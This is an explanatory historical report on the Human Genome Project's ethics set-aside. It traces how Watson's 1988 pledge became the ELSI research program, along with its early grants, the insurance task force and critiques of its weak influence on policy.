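# The Human Genome Project's ethics set-aside: a fixed budget share for studying a technology's risks

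## Background: the Human Genome Project, its funders and earlier ethics bodies

The Human Genome Project was an international effort from 1990 to 2003 to read all human DNA. In the United States, the project also spent part of its budget on research into the harm its results might do. James Watson, the project's first head at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced this funding in 1988, and a federal law has required NIH to continue it since 1993. The money goes to research on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of human genetics.

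### What the project set out to do

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, or bases, which biologists write as A, T, G and C. One full set of human chromosomes holds about 3 billion pairs of bases. The project planned to map this DNA, by finding where genes and other landmarks lie along the chromosomes, and then to sequence it, by reading the bases in order.

In 1990 the mapping and sequencing of human DNA had barely begun. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy's joint plan for the project's first five years, reported that about 1,700 genes had been mapped, out of an estimated 50,000 to 100,000. (Later counts put the total at roughly 20,000.) The longest unbroken stretch of human DNA sequenced by 1988 was 67,000 bases. The two agencies therefore left the full human sequence for a later phase, when methods might be cheaper,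 and planned to start by making maps, developing better machines and studying the smaller genomes of organisms such as yeast and roundworms.

A National Academy of Sciences panel had asked for $200 million a year over 15 years, the source of the usual $3 billion price. The government was then spending about $30 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Effort to Map Every Human Gene Sought* of February 1988, and the panel argued that its request would add only 3 percent to federal funding for biology. Congress didn't provide $200 million a year until fiscal 1995. The yearly figures in the Department of Energy's *Budget* table add up to about $3.7 billion for 1990 to 2003, and nearly three quarters of that went through NIH.

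Only a small fraction of the money paid for sequencing human DNA. The rest went to work on disease, other organisms, instruments and computing, and to the ELSI research itself. The 3 or 5 percent set aside for ELSI was therefore a share of a broad research budget, and much more money than the same percentage of sequencing spending alone. The project finished two years early, in April 2003. Its sequence covered 92 percent of the genome, according to the *Human Genome Project* fact sheet from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that ran the project. NHGRI was called the National Center for Human Genome Research until 1997, and this report uses "the NIH genome center" for both names.

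The other American funder was the Department of Energy. Congress had told the department's predecessors to study what radiation does to genes, as the department's *DOE and the HGP* recounts, and that work went back to the atomic bomb. In December 1984 the department held a meeting in Utah on whether new DNA methods could detect extra mutations among survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They could not, at any scale then feasible. But Cook-Deegan (1991), in *The Human Genome Project*, traced the department's plan to that meeting. Charles DeLisi, who ran its health research office, thought of a dedicated sequencing project in 1985 while reading a draft report on the meeting's subject.

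NIH hesitated because many biologists, who worked in small groups on questions of their own choosing, feared that a large project would take money from their grants. In *Notes from a Revolution*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, supporters of the project recall that the biochemist Martin Rechsteiner was still urging colleagues across the country to protest in 1990, calling it "a waste of national resources." The NIH director had nonetheless endorsed the project in early 1987, and for fiscal 1988 Congress gave both agencies money specifically for genome research. Cook-Deegan considered these separate budget lines the pivotal event. The ethics money also depended on them, because it was set as a percentage of the genome budget.

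### How the money reaches a researcher

Congress funds NIH mainly through one yearly appropriations act, with a separate heading for each of its research institutes and centers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026), lawmakers usually divide the money among the institutes and let each one decide how much to spend on a given research area. A law that fixes a percentage for one subject is an exception.

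In fiscal 2023, nearly 82 percent of the NIH budget went to extramural research, which is done at universities and other outside institutions. About 11 percent went to NIH's own laboratories, and the rest went to administration, buildings and upkeep.

To get an extramural grant, a researcher answers a published call for applications. A panel of mostly non-government scientists scores the proposal on its merits. The institute's advisory council then weighs that score against other considerations, such as the agency's priorities, and makes a recommendation. The institute's director makes the final decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). Applications for ELSI grants followed the same process, but Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant, wrote that NIH had no standing panel for them and assembled different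 reviewers each time from philosophy, law, theology, genetics and other fields.

This procedure gives the ethics researchers a good deal of protection, because they propose their own questions and outsiders judge the proposals. But the director of the NIH genome center, who is in charge of the science the researchers may criticize, makes the final decision on each grant.

About half of NIH's institutes used to fund applications mainly by a cut-off in the reviewers' scores, but in November 2025 NIH told them to move away from that and to read the scores in light of its priorities and budgets. An executive order of August 2025 also requires agencies, with few exceptions, to ensure they can end new grants "for convenience," according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). By April 2026 the health department had ended 1,392 NIH grants, whereas NIH had stopped fewer than six midstream in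 the 13 years before 2025. The White House planned a further order to tighten its control over NIH grants but dropped it in September 2026 after key Senate appropriators objected, according to Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026). Lim, Everett and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* that the plan could return in a new form.

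A set-aside is a part of a budget that an agency may spend only on a named purpose. The ELSI set-aside is a fixed percentage, and the amount of money it provides can vary a good deal depending on which total the percentage applies to. For example, if an institute spends 82 percent of its budget on extramural research, 5 percent of the extramural part is only 4.1 percent of the whole budget.

Congress can change a set-aside without repealing the statute behind it, as it has with another one in the health budget. A permanent statute lets the health department move between 0.2 and 1 percent of its public health agencies' "eligible" funds to other programs, originally to pay for evaluation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the yearly appropriations acts have raised the ceiling to 2.5 percent since fiscal 2010. They have also exempted some accounts that would otherwise count as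 eligible, which reduces the total to which the percentage applies.

### Why genetics caused worry

The oldest worry was eugenics, the movement to improve a population's heredity by controlling who has children. It was the rationale for state mass sterilization programs in the United States and inspired the Holocaust in Europe. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, argue that because of this history, the project's planners could not treat genetic information as harmless. The two large feasibility studies of 1988, by the National Research Council and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, both discussed ethical and social questions.

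More recent medicine had also raised doubts. Doctors could already test whether healthy people carried the gene for sickle cell disease, and could test a fetus for some disorders, after which parents might choose abortion. Hanna points out that the debate over the genome project largely revived concerns from these earlier tests. But society had dealt with genetic tests one at a time, and the project was expected to produce tests for many diseases, faster and cheaper than before.

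Discrimination was the most concrete fear. Most working Americans got their health insurance through an employer. An insurer who learned that a healthy applicant was likely to fall ill had a reason to charge more or refuse coverage, and an employer who paid for the insurance had a reason not to hire them. The two agencies asked in their 1990 plan how to keep genetic information from leading to discrimination "in areas such as insurance or employment," and whether others should be able to learn about a person's genes without their consent.

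Another concern was the gap between diagnosis and treatment. Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, was the best-known case. In 1983 researchers found a marker, a spot where the DNA differs from person to person, that members of affected families tended to inherit together with the disease. The marker showed roughly where the gene lay and let laboratories estimate a healthy relative's risk of developing the disease. But after seven years of intensive work, researchers had still not isolated the gene, Cook-Deegan wrote in 1991, and doctors had no cure. The agencies warned that for many other disorders, too, years would pass between the ability to diagnose them and the ability to treat them.

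The agencies conceded in their plan that doctors and counselors were already facing such questions. Public unease was also a danger to the project, which had no patient group lobbying for it. Cook-Deegan listed fear of how others might handle genetic information among the things that could break political support for the project.

### Earlier ways of handling such questions

American scientists and politicians had tried several kinds of ethics body before 1988. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss whether it was safe to continue recombinant DNA experiments, in which researchers join DNA from different sources. The long debate that followed led NIH to set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which reviewed and approved such experiments. The committee had power over laboratories, but its remit was the safety of research, so it had no say over how an insurer might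 use a test result years later.

A presidential commission on ethics in medicine and research issued two reports on genetics in the early 1980s. The first, *Splicing Life* (1982), dealt with gene therapy. Its central distinction was between changes to ordinary body cells, which die with the patient, and changes to eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them, which pass to descendants. The commission argued that treatments of the first kind could be morally no different from other medicine. Hanna credits the report with calming a potentially explosive debate and heading off legislation then under consideration. The commission also recommended that NIH's recombinant DNA committee review gene therapy. The committee agreed in April 1983, and by 1986 it had adopted a document setting out what researchers must address before a trial.

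The second report, on genetic screening (1983), identified the right issues in Hanna's judgment, but it received little attention until the discovery of the cystic fibrosis gene at the end of the decade reopened the argument over testing whole populations. Officials had acted quickly on the gene therapy report, although both came from the same commission, with the same standing. A likely reason for the difference is that NIH already had a gene therapy committee with authority to act on the advice, whereas screening was spread over doctors, laboratories, insurers and state governments.

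*Splicing Life* had also impressed Al Gore, then a member of the House of Representatives, who wanted permanent oversight of human genetics. His bill led to a 1985 law that set up a Biomedical Ethics Board of 12 members of Congress, three from each party in each chamber. The board appointed an advisory committee of 14 experts. In 1989, while the committee was studying human genetic engineering, LeRoy Walters, who chaired the NIH panel on gene therapy, testified that 17 reports on gene therapy already existed and that genetic testing was the subject that needed attention. The committee never produced a report on either subject. The board's members could not settle their differences over abortion, and the committee ended. The country then had no national public body to examine the genome project, just as the project was getting its funding.

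### A commission and a research set-aside

Watson proposed a research set-aside, which works differently from a commission. A president, a legislature or a department appoints a commission to give advice, and that advice has official standing even when nobody follows it. A commission can hold public hearings, include members who represent the affected groups, and address one set of recommendations to the officials who could carry them out. A research set-aside pays for studies. The researchers choose their own topics within a broad call, disagree with one another, and publish their results in journals and books, which officials don't have to read or respond to.

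Hanna thought that, on the whole, grants were a poor way to make policy. She argued that peer review can secure the quality of each study but cannot ensure that anyone studies the most pressing issue, and that only people trained to write grant applications get to take part. She also saw advantages. A grant program can pay for teaching materials, which a commission cannot, and it can support long analyses that political pressure might otherwise cut short. The end of the congressional committee somewhat supports that last point, although Hanna also observed that the presidential commission had worked in a nonpartisan way.

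The ELSI program awarded grants and also had a working group of outside experts who were supposed to develop policy options. One of its members, the ethicist Thomas Murray, warned in 1992 that such experts "lack the moral and political authority to decide what ought to be done." He thought they could clarify issues and criticize policy, but he feared that the public would mistake the program for a regulator and become less vigilant.

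The arrangement was based on what Dolan and colleagues call "the ELSI hypothesis," the idea that a formal set-aside within the genome project's own budget was the best way to get informed policy for the project. No large federal science program had tried such a set-aside before.

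## 1988 to 1990: how three percent came to be set aside

### What the planners had proposed

Officials approved the two large feasibility studies in the same hour one day in September 1986. A committee of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, took on the scientific strategy. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined the arguments for and against government funding of a genome project and the policy problems that would follow. Cook-Deegan (1993), in *Origins of the Human Genome Project*, recalled that the Office gave far more space to ethical and social questions, but that both groups thought the project had to face them directly.

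The philosopher Eric Juengst ran the ELSI branch at NIH from 1990 to 1994 and later evaluated it in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (Juengst 1996). He listed the main worries in the two reports as discrimination, the commercialization of genetics, and the risk that social agendas or doctors' own values might limit patients' freedom to decide about testing. Witnesses repeated such warnings to Congress in 1988, but according to Juengst, nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay to study these problems.

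Charles DeLisi, who had started the Department of Energy's genome program, also meant to pay for ethical analysis, and discussed it in 1987 with LeRoy Walters of the Kennedy Institute of Ethics. DeLisi left the department before anything came of it, and "the trail disappeared for two years," according to "A New Social Contract" and the chapter after it in Cook-Deegan's *The Gene Wars* (1994). Cook-Deegan was a participant as well as a historian. He wrote the Office of Technology Assessment's genome report and later sat on the ELSI working group.

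Others wanted a body with official standing. In April 1988 the activist Jeremy Rifkin proposed at a press conference a "Human Genome Policy Board" with an advisory committee, modeled on the congressional ethics board, which failed soon afterward. Several respected lawyers and geneticists endorsed the proposal.

Some members of Congress were uneasy too. In 1986 an adviser to Senator Orrin Hatch, the senior Republican on the committee responsible for NIH, asked DeLisi whether genome research would lead to more prenatal diagnosis and abortion. The adviser raised the matter again with NIH in 1987 and warned that the human genetics program would be in jeopardy unless it explicitly addressed ethics. In June 1988 Senator Barbara Mikulski told Cook-Deegan she feared that "go-go" science would outrun prudent policy. These conversations were mostly private, and Cook-Deegan thought they had little to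 do with the agencies' planning until late 1989. But NIH officials knew that the project could lose votes over ethics.

### Watson's answer to a reporter

James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for working out the structure of DNA, became head of genome research at NIH on October 1, 1988. At the press conference on his appointment, he told a reporter who had asked a question that the project would spend part of its budget on the social and ethical effects of genetics. "We should devote real money to discussing these issues," Watson said. He had not consulted anyone else at NIH. Juengst suggested that the real hero of the story might be the reporter, whose name no account gives.

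When Watson promised a share of the genome budget, his office had no money and did not yet control that budget. Elke Jordan, who managed the office from day to day, recalled in *Challenges in the Early Years of the Human Genome Project* that it started in an attic with "two empty desks, a pad of paper, and a pen." Congress had given that year's genome funds to another part of NIH, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences.

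Accounts of the announcement differ. Juengst dated it to October 1, which was a Saturday, and Cook-Deegan's 1993 paper put it in September. Juengst gave the promised share as "3 to 5 percent," while Cook-Deegan gave it as "3 percent or so." Jordan remembered that the idea came to Watson at one of many public talks about the project, and he mentioned only 5 percent. The press conference is better supported, because Juengst could cite a New York Times article from October 4, 1988, while Jordan was writing decades later. Jordan's 5 percent is probably the later figure.

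None of these participants connected the number with an estimate of how much research the issues needed. Watson's explanation suggests there was no such estimate. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he recalled suddenly having to hold a press conference and naming 3 percent "without thinking." He added that nobody had forced him and that it was probably the wisest thing he had done in a decade.

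Watson fixed the share before anyone had drawn up a list of things to spend it on. NIH issued its first call for ELSI grant applications in March 1989, five months after the announcement, and asked applicants what the concerns were and which ethical and legal questions needed attention. Bettie Graham, who was running the grants program until NIH could hire someone permanent, said, "We have very little experience in the area."

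Choosing a percentage in this way committed the project to ethics funding early, and the amount would grow with the project. But it gave nobody a way to judge whether 3 percent was too little or too much. The amount was small at first. Cook-Deegan's 1993 paper put the NIH genome budget at $28.2 million for fiscal 1989 and $59.5 million for 1990, so 3 percent came to at most $0.8 million and then $1.8 million. By fiscal 1992 the budget was $104.8 million, and 5 percent of it was $5.2 million. The possible ethics money had grown about sixfold in three years, more because the genome budget had nearly quadrupled than because the percentage had risen.

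### From a remark to a program

Watson now had to find people to carry out the promise. Three weeks after taking office, he attended a genome meeting in Valencia, Spain. Over a meal there, he, the NIH director and others discussed who should represent human genetics on the project's advisory committee. Nancy Wexler, a psychologist whose mother had died of Huntington's disease, was at the table. She had helped organize the search for the Huntington's gene. According to Cook-Deegan, the first reason for appointing her was to bring a broader view of human genetics to a committee of laboratory scientists. When the committee split into working groups, she was the only member with the standing to lead one on ethics.

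Dolan and colleagues write that that group was created in January 1989 and first met formally on September 14 and 15. The members wrote a mission statement, and NIH then replaced the vague questions from March with a call listing nine research topics.

The Department of Energy still had no money set aside for ethics. On November 9, 1989, Al Gore, by then chair of the Senate's subcommittee on science, technology and space, held the first congressional hearing devoted to the social implications of the genome project. Watson could see what Gore wanted and included the ELSI program in his opening statement. Robert Wood, the acting head of the Energy Department's health research office, spoke next. According to Cook-Deegan, Gore pushed the microphone aside during Wood's prepared statement and asked his staff whether the department had matched the NIH commitment. Gore then interrupted Wood to ask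 him directly.

Wood replied that the department cared about the issues but that NIH would address them. Gore didn't accept this. He told Wood that people would look at the money to judge how seriously to take the department, and asked for a comparable commitment in the two agencies' joint plan. He also warned that the question would come up at future hearings, and Senator John Kerry supported him.

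At a joint advisory meeting in December, Ben Barnhart, who directed the department's genome program, was still not certain that the department would pay for ethics directly. Watson told him, "If you don't, Congress will chop your head off." Three directors of genome programs at the national laboratories agreed with Watson, and the Secretary of Energy was also interested. The department became a joint sponsor of Wexler's group and committed 3 percent of its genome research money to ethics. In Juengst's words, it was "embarrassed into" doing so. Three percent of its fiscal 1990 genome budget of $27.2 million was about $0.8 million.

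The two agencies published their first five-year plan in April 1990. Its first ELSI goal was to develop programs for understanding the project's implications, and its second was to define the major issues and draft initial policy options. NIH's ELSI share was to rise from 3 to 5 percent of the genome center's grant money over the first three years. Dolan and colleagues date the rise to 1991, but Watson told Congress that it came in 1992. He also said he would not be surprised to see the share reach 10 percent within five years. It is unclear why the planners chose 5 percent, and none of the accounts ties either that figure or Watson's 10 percent to an estimate of need.

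### What Congress did and did not decide

Cook-Deegan described the decision to set the money aside as Watson's alone. Juengst called the belief that Congress made NIH do it "a common misapprehension" and wrote that the House subcommittee that funds NIH was as surprised and skeptical as most biomedical researchers when Watson announced it.

Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who later directed the ELSI program, give Congress a larger role. In *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, they write that the share "quickly became codified in the funding legislation," and that Congress was so committed to the idea that it also provided a set-aside for the Department of Energy. But the law they cite for this is from 1993, almost five years after Watson's announcement. In the other accounts, Senator Gore pressed an Energy Department official at a hearing, and the department then gave way.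 Gore did not need a statute, because officials who depend on Congress for their budget each year have good reason to do what an influential senator asks.

Congress as a whole became involved in 1990, when the genome center had its first budget hearings as a separate part of NIH. David Obey, a Democrat on the House subcommittee, questioned Watson at length and suggested that it might be best for genome research to wait until the law better protected genetic information. In its report on the 1991 budget, the House committee then told NIH to plan how to deal with the ethical issues and to develop specific policy options. Cook-Deegan thought this both ratified Watson's precedent and went beyond it by pushing for policy work.

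The NIH share was therefore voluntary for its first years, although Gore's hearing and Obey's questions soon made it hard to withdraw. The Energy Department's share was voluntary only in that no law required it, and Watson's announcement gave Gore a figure to hold the department to.

### Objections from scientists

On June 15, 1990, Watson described the program to the directors of the NIH institutes. A senior official asked why he wanted to spend so much on "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'." Watson answered that, for better or worse, the public was already concerned and "the cat was out of the bag." The official replied, "But why inflate the cat? Why put the cat on TV?"

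One of the two objections in this exchange was that the program wasted money. NIH grants were getting harder to win, and many genome researchers thought the money would do more good in a laboratory. Boyer and McEwen recall that some of these researchers called the program welfare for bioethicists. Watson's reply doesn't answer this objection, since public worry is not evidence that research by ethicists is worth its cost. In 1990 there were hardly any results to judge the research by.

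The other objection was that a special fund would cause alarm, because people might conclude that genetics was unusually dangerous if it was the only science with its own ethics budget. Juengst conceded that doctors already used tests that revealed a risk they could do little about, from HIV tests to cholesterol screening. Nobody had set aside a share of those research budgets for ethics. The fund might even prompt insurance companies to start using genetic information. Later critics made a similar point about genetic exceptionalism, the view that genetic information is so unlike other medical information that it needs special rules.

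Watson had a stronger case here. Senator Hatch's office made its approach two years before Watson's announcement, and Rifkin held his press conference six months before it. In 1989, when the ELSI program had barely begun, Time magazine ran a cover story on the genome project and gave two of its five pages to ethical and social effects. So the program did not create the concern, but it could still have increased it, which was what the official meant by inflating the cat. Watson's reply did not rule that out.

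Some people also worried about the money's effect on bioethics. When someone at an early workshop asked the geneticist Eric Lander whether the genome project would distort research in molecular biology, he replied that it was "much more likely to distort research in bioethics." Cook-Deegan, who supported the program, came to a similar view. Other subjects in bioethics had little funding, and many university programs added work on genetics because money was available for it.

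### Why Watson did it

Some critics of the genome project suspected Watson of buying off or distracting its opponents, and this charge became part of a later dispute over the program's independence. People closer to him also disagreed about his reasons.

In a 1999 book, the law professor Lori Andrews reported that Watson said he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done" (quoted in Carvalho 2012, *The Human Genome Project and ELSI*). This is the least flattering evidence about the set-aside's origins, but it is weak evidence that Watson planned for the group to achieve nothing. The remark is known only through Andrews, who chaired the ELSI working group from 1995 and resigned in protest in 1996 over interference by the genome center. She was well placed to hear such remarks, but she also had reason to think badly of the arrangement. Watson liked to provoke and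 may have been joking. The remark also fits badly with what he said around 1988, when he wanted the project to be candid about possible abuses and to suggest laws against them.

There is much better evidence that Watson wanted to protect the project. He wrote in 1992 that it had to find ways to protect people's privacy "so that these fears do not sabotage the project." Hanna reported the view that he was wise to act before lawmakers could hold up research with hasty regulation, and the more grudging view that the ethics money was an "unavoidable political tax" on the science. Rifkin's proposed board and Obey's talk of delay show that the danger was real. Jordan thought the tactic worked at once: "Instead of writing complaining letters, the community now set to work writing grant applications." Jordan, an administrator, meant this as high praise, but suspicious critics were saying something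 similar.

Juengst described this motive as enlightened self-interest. If public fear could stop people from using the project's maps and tests, the project had reason to spend money on removing it, as it would with a technical obstacle. Juengst also offered a more generous explanation. Many of the project's leaders had lived through the recombinant DNA debate of the 1970s and remembered it as a success for scientists who policed themselves, and some had come to see public discussion of their work as a normal part of science. However, the fullest statement of Watson's reasons along these lines dates from 1992, and Juengst co-wrote it, so it is a poor guide to what Watson was thinking when he spoke in front of a reporter four years earlier.

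Watson's statements about the ethical problems conflict. In 1988 he said the problems of genetic privacy "are with us now." In the Academy of Achievement interview he said he had known the subject was important, and spoke of a "genetic underclass" of people born with unlucky genes. But in 2000 the Daily Bruin, the student newspaper at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported him as saying that the project had spent 3 percent on ethical discussion from the start and that he thought there was an ethical problem "only now."

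His conduct is more informative. According to Hanna, Watson felt strongly that the working group should include Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist who was skeptical of the genome project. Someone who only wanted to avoid controversy would probably have picked a friendlier member. The best evidence that Watson was sincere dates from the early 1970s, when there was no genome budget to protect. Most prominent scientists then opposed a national commission on medical ethics, and Watson was one of the few who supported it. He told a House committee that the use of new reproductive technologies in humans was "a decision not for scientists at all" and that the public had to make it. It seems likely that he believed in public discussion of genetics and also saw that paying for it would help the project. In 1988, though, he offered research grants rather than the important public committees he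 had asked for in the 1970s to inform the country.

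## 1990 to 1995: the first grants and the attempt to make policy

### How the program worked

The ELSI working group had the job of turning Watson's 3 percent into a program. Nancy Wexler chaired the group, and its six other members were experts in genetics, law and ethics. The group set out its two main tasks in its December 1989 *Report of the Working Group on Ethical, Legal and Social Issues*. It would steer research by choosing topics for grants and refining them through workshops and commissioned papers. It would also develop policy options so that genetic information would benefit people rather than harm them.

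The working group's six experts were badly placed for the policy work. Hanna explained that federal rules treat working groups as temporary, so the experts were technically consultants whom the genome center's director could dismiss at any time. Juengst added that, under the law on advisory committees, the group did not exist between its meetings. The staff who might have written policy papers were busy running the grants.

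In the call for applications that replaced the vague one of March 1989, NIH (1990) invited research on nine topics:

1. fairness in the use of genetic information, for example by insurers, employers, courts, schools and the military
2. the effects on people of learning about their own genes
3. privacy, and who owns and controls genetic information
4. genetic counseling, including tests for diseases that have no treatment
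5. decisions about having children
6. the use of genetics in ordinary medical practice
7. past misuses of genetics, such as eugenics
8. commercialization, including patents, access to data and scientists' openness with one another
9. philosophical questions, such as what counts as a disease and how far genes determine a person's life

NIH preferred policy arguments to data. It gave priority to studies of what laws and professional rules should be, and refused to fund general surveys. Conferences had to produce something specific, such as recommendations. Applicants had to address the full range of views on their issue and show that they knew the underlying biology or would learn it. NIH also offered fellowships for biologists to study ethics or law, and for scholars from the humanities and social sciences to train in genome research.

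In early 1990, Watson's 3 percent was still only a target. NIH told applicants that there was "no set-aside of funds" for this research, but that the genome program was prepared to spend at least 3 percent of its resources on it if enough good applications arrived.

### What the early money bought

NIH soon had more proposals than it could pay for. NHGRI's *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*, which covers 1990 to 1995, reports just over 20 applications in the first year and about 75 annually after that. NIH funded between 20 and 25 percent of them. Over the period, it supported 126 projects and related activities, which led to more than 150 articles and books.

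The program had spent almost $20 million by 1994. This was a lot for bioethics but very little by the standards of genome research. Juengst noted that the ELSI program had spent a little over $10 million up to 1993, about what a single genome scientist, Eric Lander, received in that year alone.

The first grants, totaling nearly $900,000, went to eight researchers, all white men at universities or policy institutes who had already published widely on the subjects they proposed to study. Hanna pointed out that even the project titles were alike, such as "Ethical and Legal Implications of Genetic Testing." Members of the working group were also leaders or key staff on some funded projects, although she found no evidence that they had influenced the choice of grants.

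The program later drew a wider range of people. By the time of NHGRI's review, women led 46 percent of current projects, and the applicants included sociologists, psychologists and doctors as well as philosophers and lawyers. Among the grantees, the National Research Council studied the use of DNA evidence in criminal cases, the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin examined how popular culture portrays genes, and the Council of State Governments taught state officials and legislators about genetics.

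The program deliberately excluded some questions. Juengst conceded that it could not fund debate on whether the genome project was worth its cost compared with other uses of public money, because the program started from the assumption that genome research was valuable. Two early grantees, George Annas and Sherman Elias, thought this unremarkable, since nobody should expect a project to pay for an objective assessment of its own priority. Their point is fair, but no other funder had a duty to pay for one.

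The program neglected commercial interests by accident, and this did more damage. Commercialization was the eighth of the nine topics in 1990, but a year later it was missing from the program's three priorities: privacy, the introduction of new tests into medicine, and fairness in the use of genetic information. Several members of the working group blamed the group's lack of diversity. One of them, Robert Cook-Deegan, told Hanna that the group had assumed other staff at the genome center were dealing with patents and conflicts of interest.

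A dispute then broke out at NIH over whether to patent DNA copied from active genes, and over possible conflicts of interest among genome officials and researchers. It set Watson against the NIH director, Bernadine Healy, and contributed to his resignation in 1992. Hanna considered the dispute the genome project's first policy consequence, but she could find only one ELSI grant that directly addressed it, a $100,000 study of ties between universities and companies. Hoke's *Active and Recently Completed NIH ELSI Research Projects* lists that study as running from February 1993 to July 1995, so it began after Watson had left. Congress gave the patent question to its Office of Technology Assessment instead.

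### The task force on genetic information and insurance

The House committee that funds NIH had asked for policy options as well as research. William Raub, then NIH's acting director, replied in January 1991 with *The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Human Genome Research*, which listed possible measures for each of the three priorities. On insurance, for example, Congress could extend the federal law on employee benefits, states could limit what insurers may ask, or insurers could write their own rules. Raub recommended none of these measures. The program would spend the next five years analyzing them, and a new task force would work out options for insurance.

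The working group created this task force because its own members included no insurers or patient representatives. Human Genome News' *Insurance Task Force Makes Recommendations* (1993) dates the task force to May 1991, but Raub had told Congress in January that it already existed. Two working group members led it, the ethicist Thomas Murray and the molecular biologist Jonathan Beckwith, whom Watson had wanted as a skeptic. Four of its 15 members came from the insurance industry's trade associations and two from patient groups. Others were lawyers, doctors and scholars, several of whom had ELSI grants to study insurance.

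The NIH-DOE Working Group's report *Genetic Information and Health Insurance* (1993) begins with the irony that more accurate medical prediction, which ought to help people, would also let insurers sort applicants more finely and make coverage unaffordable for more of them. Some people would avoid a test that could help them prevent a disease or treat it early. Others might have to disclose genetic information to get affordable coverage. A person's test result could also count against relatives who had never been tested.

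The task force thought a law that protected only genetic information was unlikely to work. It argued that other medical information can be just as sensitive, and that medical records mix the two. If a patient tells a doctor that her mother and aunt had breast cancer, the note in her file is genetic information. Researchers were also finding that common diseases have both genetic and other causes, so it was becoming harder to say which facts about a patient were genetic. The task force concluded that any strict standard for genetic information would have to cover all health information.

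This was an argument against genetic exceptionalism, though it came from a program that existed because people thought genetics was special. It also made the task much bigger, because a rule that insurers may not consider anyone's health works only if healthy people take part too. Otherwise, people can wait until they are ill to buy insurance, and premiums rise for everyone who is still insured. The task force therefore recommended universal participation in a program of basic health services, including genetic testing and counseling. It also recommended that past, present or future health not affect anyone's coverage or what they paid for it, and that coverage not depend on having a job or disclosing health information.

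Until then, the task force wanted insurers to consider a moratorium on using genetic tests to assess applicants. A special rule for genetic information fits badly with the rest of the argument. But the moratorium was to be a voluntary stopgap, and the task force was asking much less of insurers than in its main recommendations.

Some genome scientists thought the group had lost touch with their field. Juengst quoted one who complained that if the group wanted to reform health care, it should "let Hillary pay for it." Hillary Clinton was then leading the White House task force on health reform. According to Juengst, the insurance report went to that task force, and Wexler briefed Clinton on it between courses at an awards dinner. Juengst dated the submission to 1992, but the Clinton administration took office in January 1993, and the report is dated May 10 of that year.

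Juengst wrote that the report's argument became part of Clinton's public case for reform, and that the administration put the report's recommendations into its 1993 bill. This is weak evidence of influence on universal coverage, because the administration already wanted that and the insurance task force had written its report in anticipation of such a reform. The details of a later bill are better evidence. Juengst (1994), in *News from the NCHGR-NIH ELSI Program*, reported that Senator Ted Kennedy's version listed genetic testing and counseling among its guaranteed benefits and named "genetic predispositions" among the conditions that insurers could not use to exclude people. Juengst credited working group members' efforts for both provisions.

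None of the reform bills became law. By then the insurance task force had dissolved, and the Coalition of People with Genes, a committee of lobbyists and patient organizations, had taken its case to Congress. The task force had advised against treating genetic information separately, but two years later the working group supported rules that did so. In July 1995 it held a workshop on genetic discrimination in health insurance with a breast cancer partnership, and the two groups then published recommendations against such discrimination. Members of Congress introduced several bills on genetic discrimination soon afterward, and NHGRI credits the recommendations with some part in a number of them. The working group probably changed its position because general reform had collapsed and a narrow rule was now the only protection likely to pass.

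### The case that the design could not produce policy

Doubts about the program's policy work had reached Congress by October 1991. *Congress Hears Testimony on ELSI Issues* (Human Genome News, 1991) describes the second of the House Committee on Government Operations' hearings on genetic privacy. Representative Bob Wise asked Healy what would happen if an ELSI paper contained a valuable idea for a law. Healy answered that such papers were independent and open to everyone, including Congress. If one called for legislation, the health department would review it, and it might then go to the White House. To her knowledge, this had not happened yet.

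The committee published its conclusions on April 2, 1992. It accepted that the program was a good way to fund research, but complained that neither agency had a clear timetable, goal or set of priorities for it. "There is no existing policy process that will use the results," the committee wrote. It wanted the health and energy secretaries to jointly set up an advisory commission. The committee argued that insurers, employers, consumers and other affected groups did not need to help choose research topics but had to have a say in policy. The secretaries had not created the commission by 1995.

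Hanna made this criticism most fully in her 1995 chapter on the program, subtitled "A Missed Opportunity?" In her view, the basic flaw was that the program had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to the people who did. NIH had promised to make policy on the confidentiality of test results, the quality of laboratories and the qualifications of doctors. She called these "awesome goals for an entire government," and the working group had only seven members.

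The grants did not fill the gap, because nobody had the job of combining the researchers' results into something a legislator could use. One grantee hoped to reach "a general audience of intelligent readers." The grants were also slow, since NIH took about nine months to decide on an application before research could begin. Hanna argued that the program had to be ahead of an issue to be useful and was often behind it. The insurance industry, for instance, had published its own report on genetic testing before the ELSI task force finished. She also doubted that insurers, employers and unions would accept the advice of a small group with no authority.

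A study that the program had paid for gave the critics some support. In *Assessing Genetic Risks*, an Institute of Medicine panel asked for a broadly representative national committee to set standards for genetic tests, according to a summary archived by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Benowitz reported in *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress* that Paul Billings, who had served on the insurance task force, later thought the program had fallen short in creating a "regulatory arena."

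Hanna wanted to keep the program but give it a larger and more diverse working group, with its own research staff and a regular series of readable reports. Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson at the genome center, began moving in that direction in December 1993, enlarging the group and paying for two staff positions. The agencies disbanded the working group in 1997, after a dispute over its independence.

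### Juengst's "un-commission"

Juengst thought Collins was making a mistake. In his view, the working group itself did very little. Its members met only occasionally, and most of the results came from grantees who cared about a subject because they had spent years on it. He proposed that NIH treat these researchers as an "un-commission," a lasting community of experts who would develop policy themselves, with the doctors, officials and patients they knew.

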